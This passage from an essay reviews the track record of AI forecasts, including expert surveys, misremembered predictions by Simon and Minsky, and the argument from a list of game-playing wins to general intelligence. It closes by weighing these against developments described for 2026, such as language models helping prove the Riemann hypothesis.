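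Some of the largest errors concern mathematics, and they became clear only after Levermore's check. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave AI an even chance of matching the best students in the Putnam competition, an American mathematics contest, in about 34 years (around 2050), and of doing research mathematics in 43 years (around 2060). The Olympiad gold medal that Patel mentioned suggests that the first date was much too late, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came more than 30 years before the second. The proof is a much harder result than most published theorems, though it does not quite meet the survey's definition, which required AI to choose and prove publishable theorems routinely and without help.

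### Which forecasts do people remember?

The famous wrong forecasts are also a selection. Mitchell quotes Simon's 1960 prediction that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016), who looked up the originals of many early forecasts, found that Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough surroundings and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser thinks this makes it less clear that Simon meant machines with fully human abilities. But this expectation may qualify only the economic part of the forecast, because people can have a comparative advantage even if machines can do everything.

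Another well-known prediction may never have been made. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser lists errors elsewhere in the article, which called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Cautious forecasts get less attention than optimistic ones. J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that the period in which people and computers would think together might last 10 years or 500. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, which proved wrong, while 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42% later.

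Writers on AlphaGo tend to choose forecasts that were too pessimistic, unlike writers on AI winters, who tend to choose ones that were too optimistic. For example, den Hengst recalls that most experts had thought victory at Go was a couple of decades away, and was surprised to find the game in a 2012 book on reinforcement learning, in a chapter on the future. Coulom's forecast is also more famous than Hsu's and Yamashita's. A fair test needs forecasts collected before the outcomes were known, like those Grace and colleagues gathered.

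### From a list of wins to general intelligence

1. AI has overtaken people at one difficult task after another.
2. General intelligence consists of more tasks of the same kind.
3. Therefore general intelligence is near.

In *AlphaGo*, which announced the program in January 2016, Silver and Hassabis listed earlier wins at noughts and crosses, checkers, chess, *Jeopardy!* and Atari. They did not draw this conclusion, but readers could easily draw it from such a list. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book as saying that some early researchers went further, believing that a program able to play great chess would reveal the core of human thought.

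Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, disputes the second premise. People couldn't see that chess doesn't require general intelligence until they had built good chess programs, so each win also revealed more of the remaining problem. Wins can be too similar to count separately. Nobody expects a tennis player who takes all four major titles to win the Tour de France as well. According to the essay, the tasks AI had mastered by then needed no background knowledge of a particular job and no long process of revision.

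Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such disputes depend more on beliefs about history than on technical facts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that every technology eventually levels off but expects a new one to take over each time, so that progress as a whole accelerates. Brooks also expects further breakthroughs but sees no law that determines how often they come, and a list of past wins is consistent with both views.

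### What 2026 adds to a timeline that ended in 2019

At the end of 2019, GPT-2 looked less impressive than OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Pluribus, which had all made headlines that year. But the general-purpose language models of 2026 descend from the transformer and GPT-2. These models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The timeline included the transformer and GPT-2, but nothing in their dates or headlines showed that they mattered most.

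Several sceptical readings now look wrong. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were principled reasons why neural networks could not explain structured thinking, a view that Rothschild considers no longer plausible. Brooks was probably right in 2017 that no program understood a page of code as well as a student after a month of lessons, but the gap closed within a decade. Second Thoughts predicted that models would have trouble with long tasks that need planning and revision, but models in 2026 do many software tasks of that kind. The belief that narrow successes can never lead to broad ability also looks wrong, because models gained broad ability by learning to predict the next word, which was about as narrow a task as any in the timeline.

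Some optimistic readings of the milestones were also wrong. The champion game programs did not develop into general ones, and their methods became useful to language models only when combined with training on human text. Progress on physical tasks was slow. Mitchell quotes a prediction from a 2016 article that there would be 10 million self-driving cars by 2020, and the industry fell far short. A list that gave every victory equal weight would not have shown that AI would improve faster at programming than at folding laundry.

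It remains unclear when general intelligence will arrive, partly because experts' answers depend so much on which question they are asked. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance within 45 years. For others, who were asked a logically similar question about every occupation, the forecast was 122 years. For the job of AI researcher alone, the medians ranged from 80 to 124 years depending on where the respondents had studied. Yet anyone who expects machines to do every task within 45 years should expect them to do AI research by then too. Ten years after the survey, AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, while people still direct it.

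The events of 2026 don't settle Sutton's objection either. A model that has helped prove a famous theorem may still be unable to keep learning from its daily work, as a squirrel can. Success in mathematics, where a computer can check every step, is weak evidence that a model will do well on tasks that can't be checked this way.
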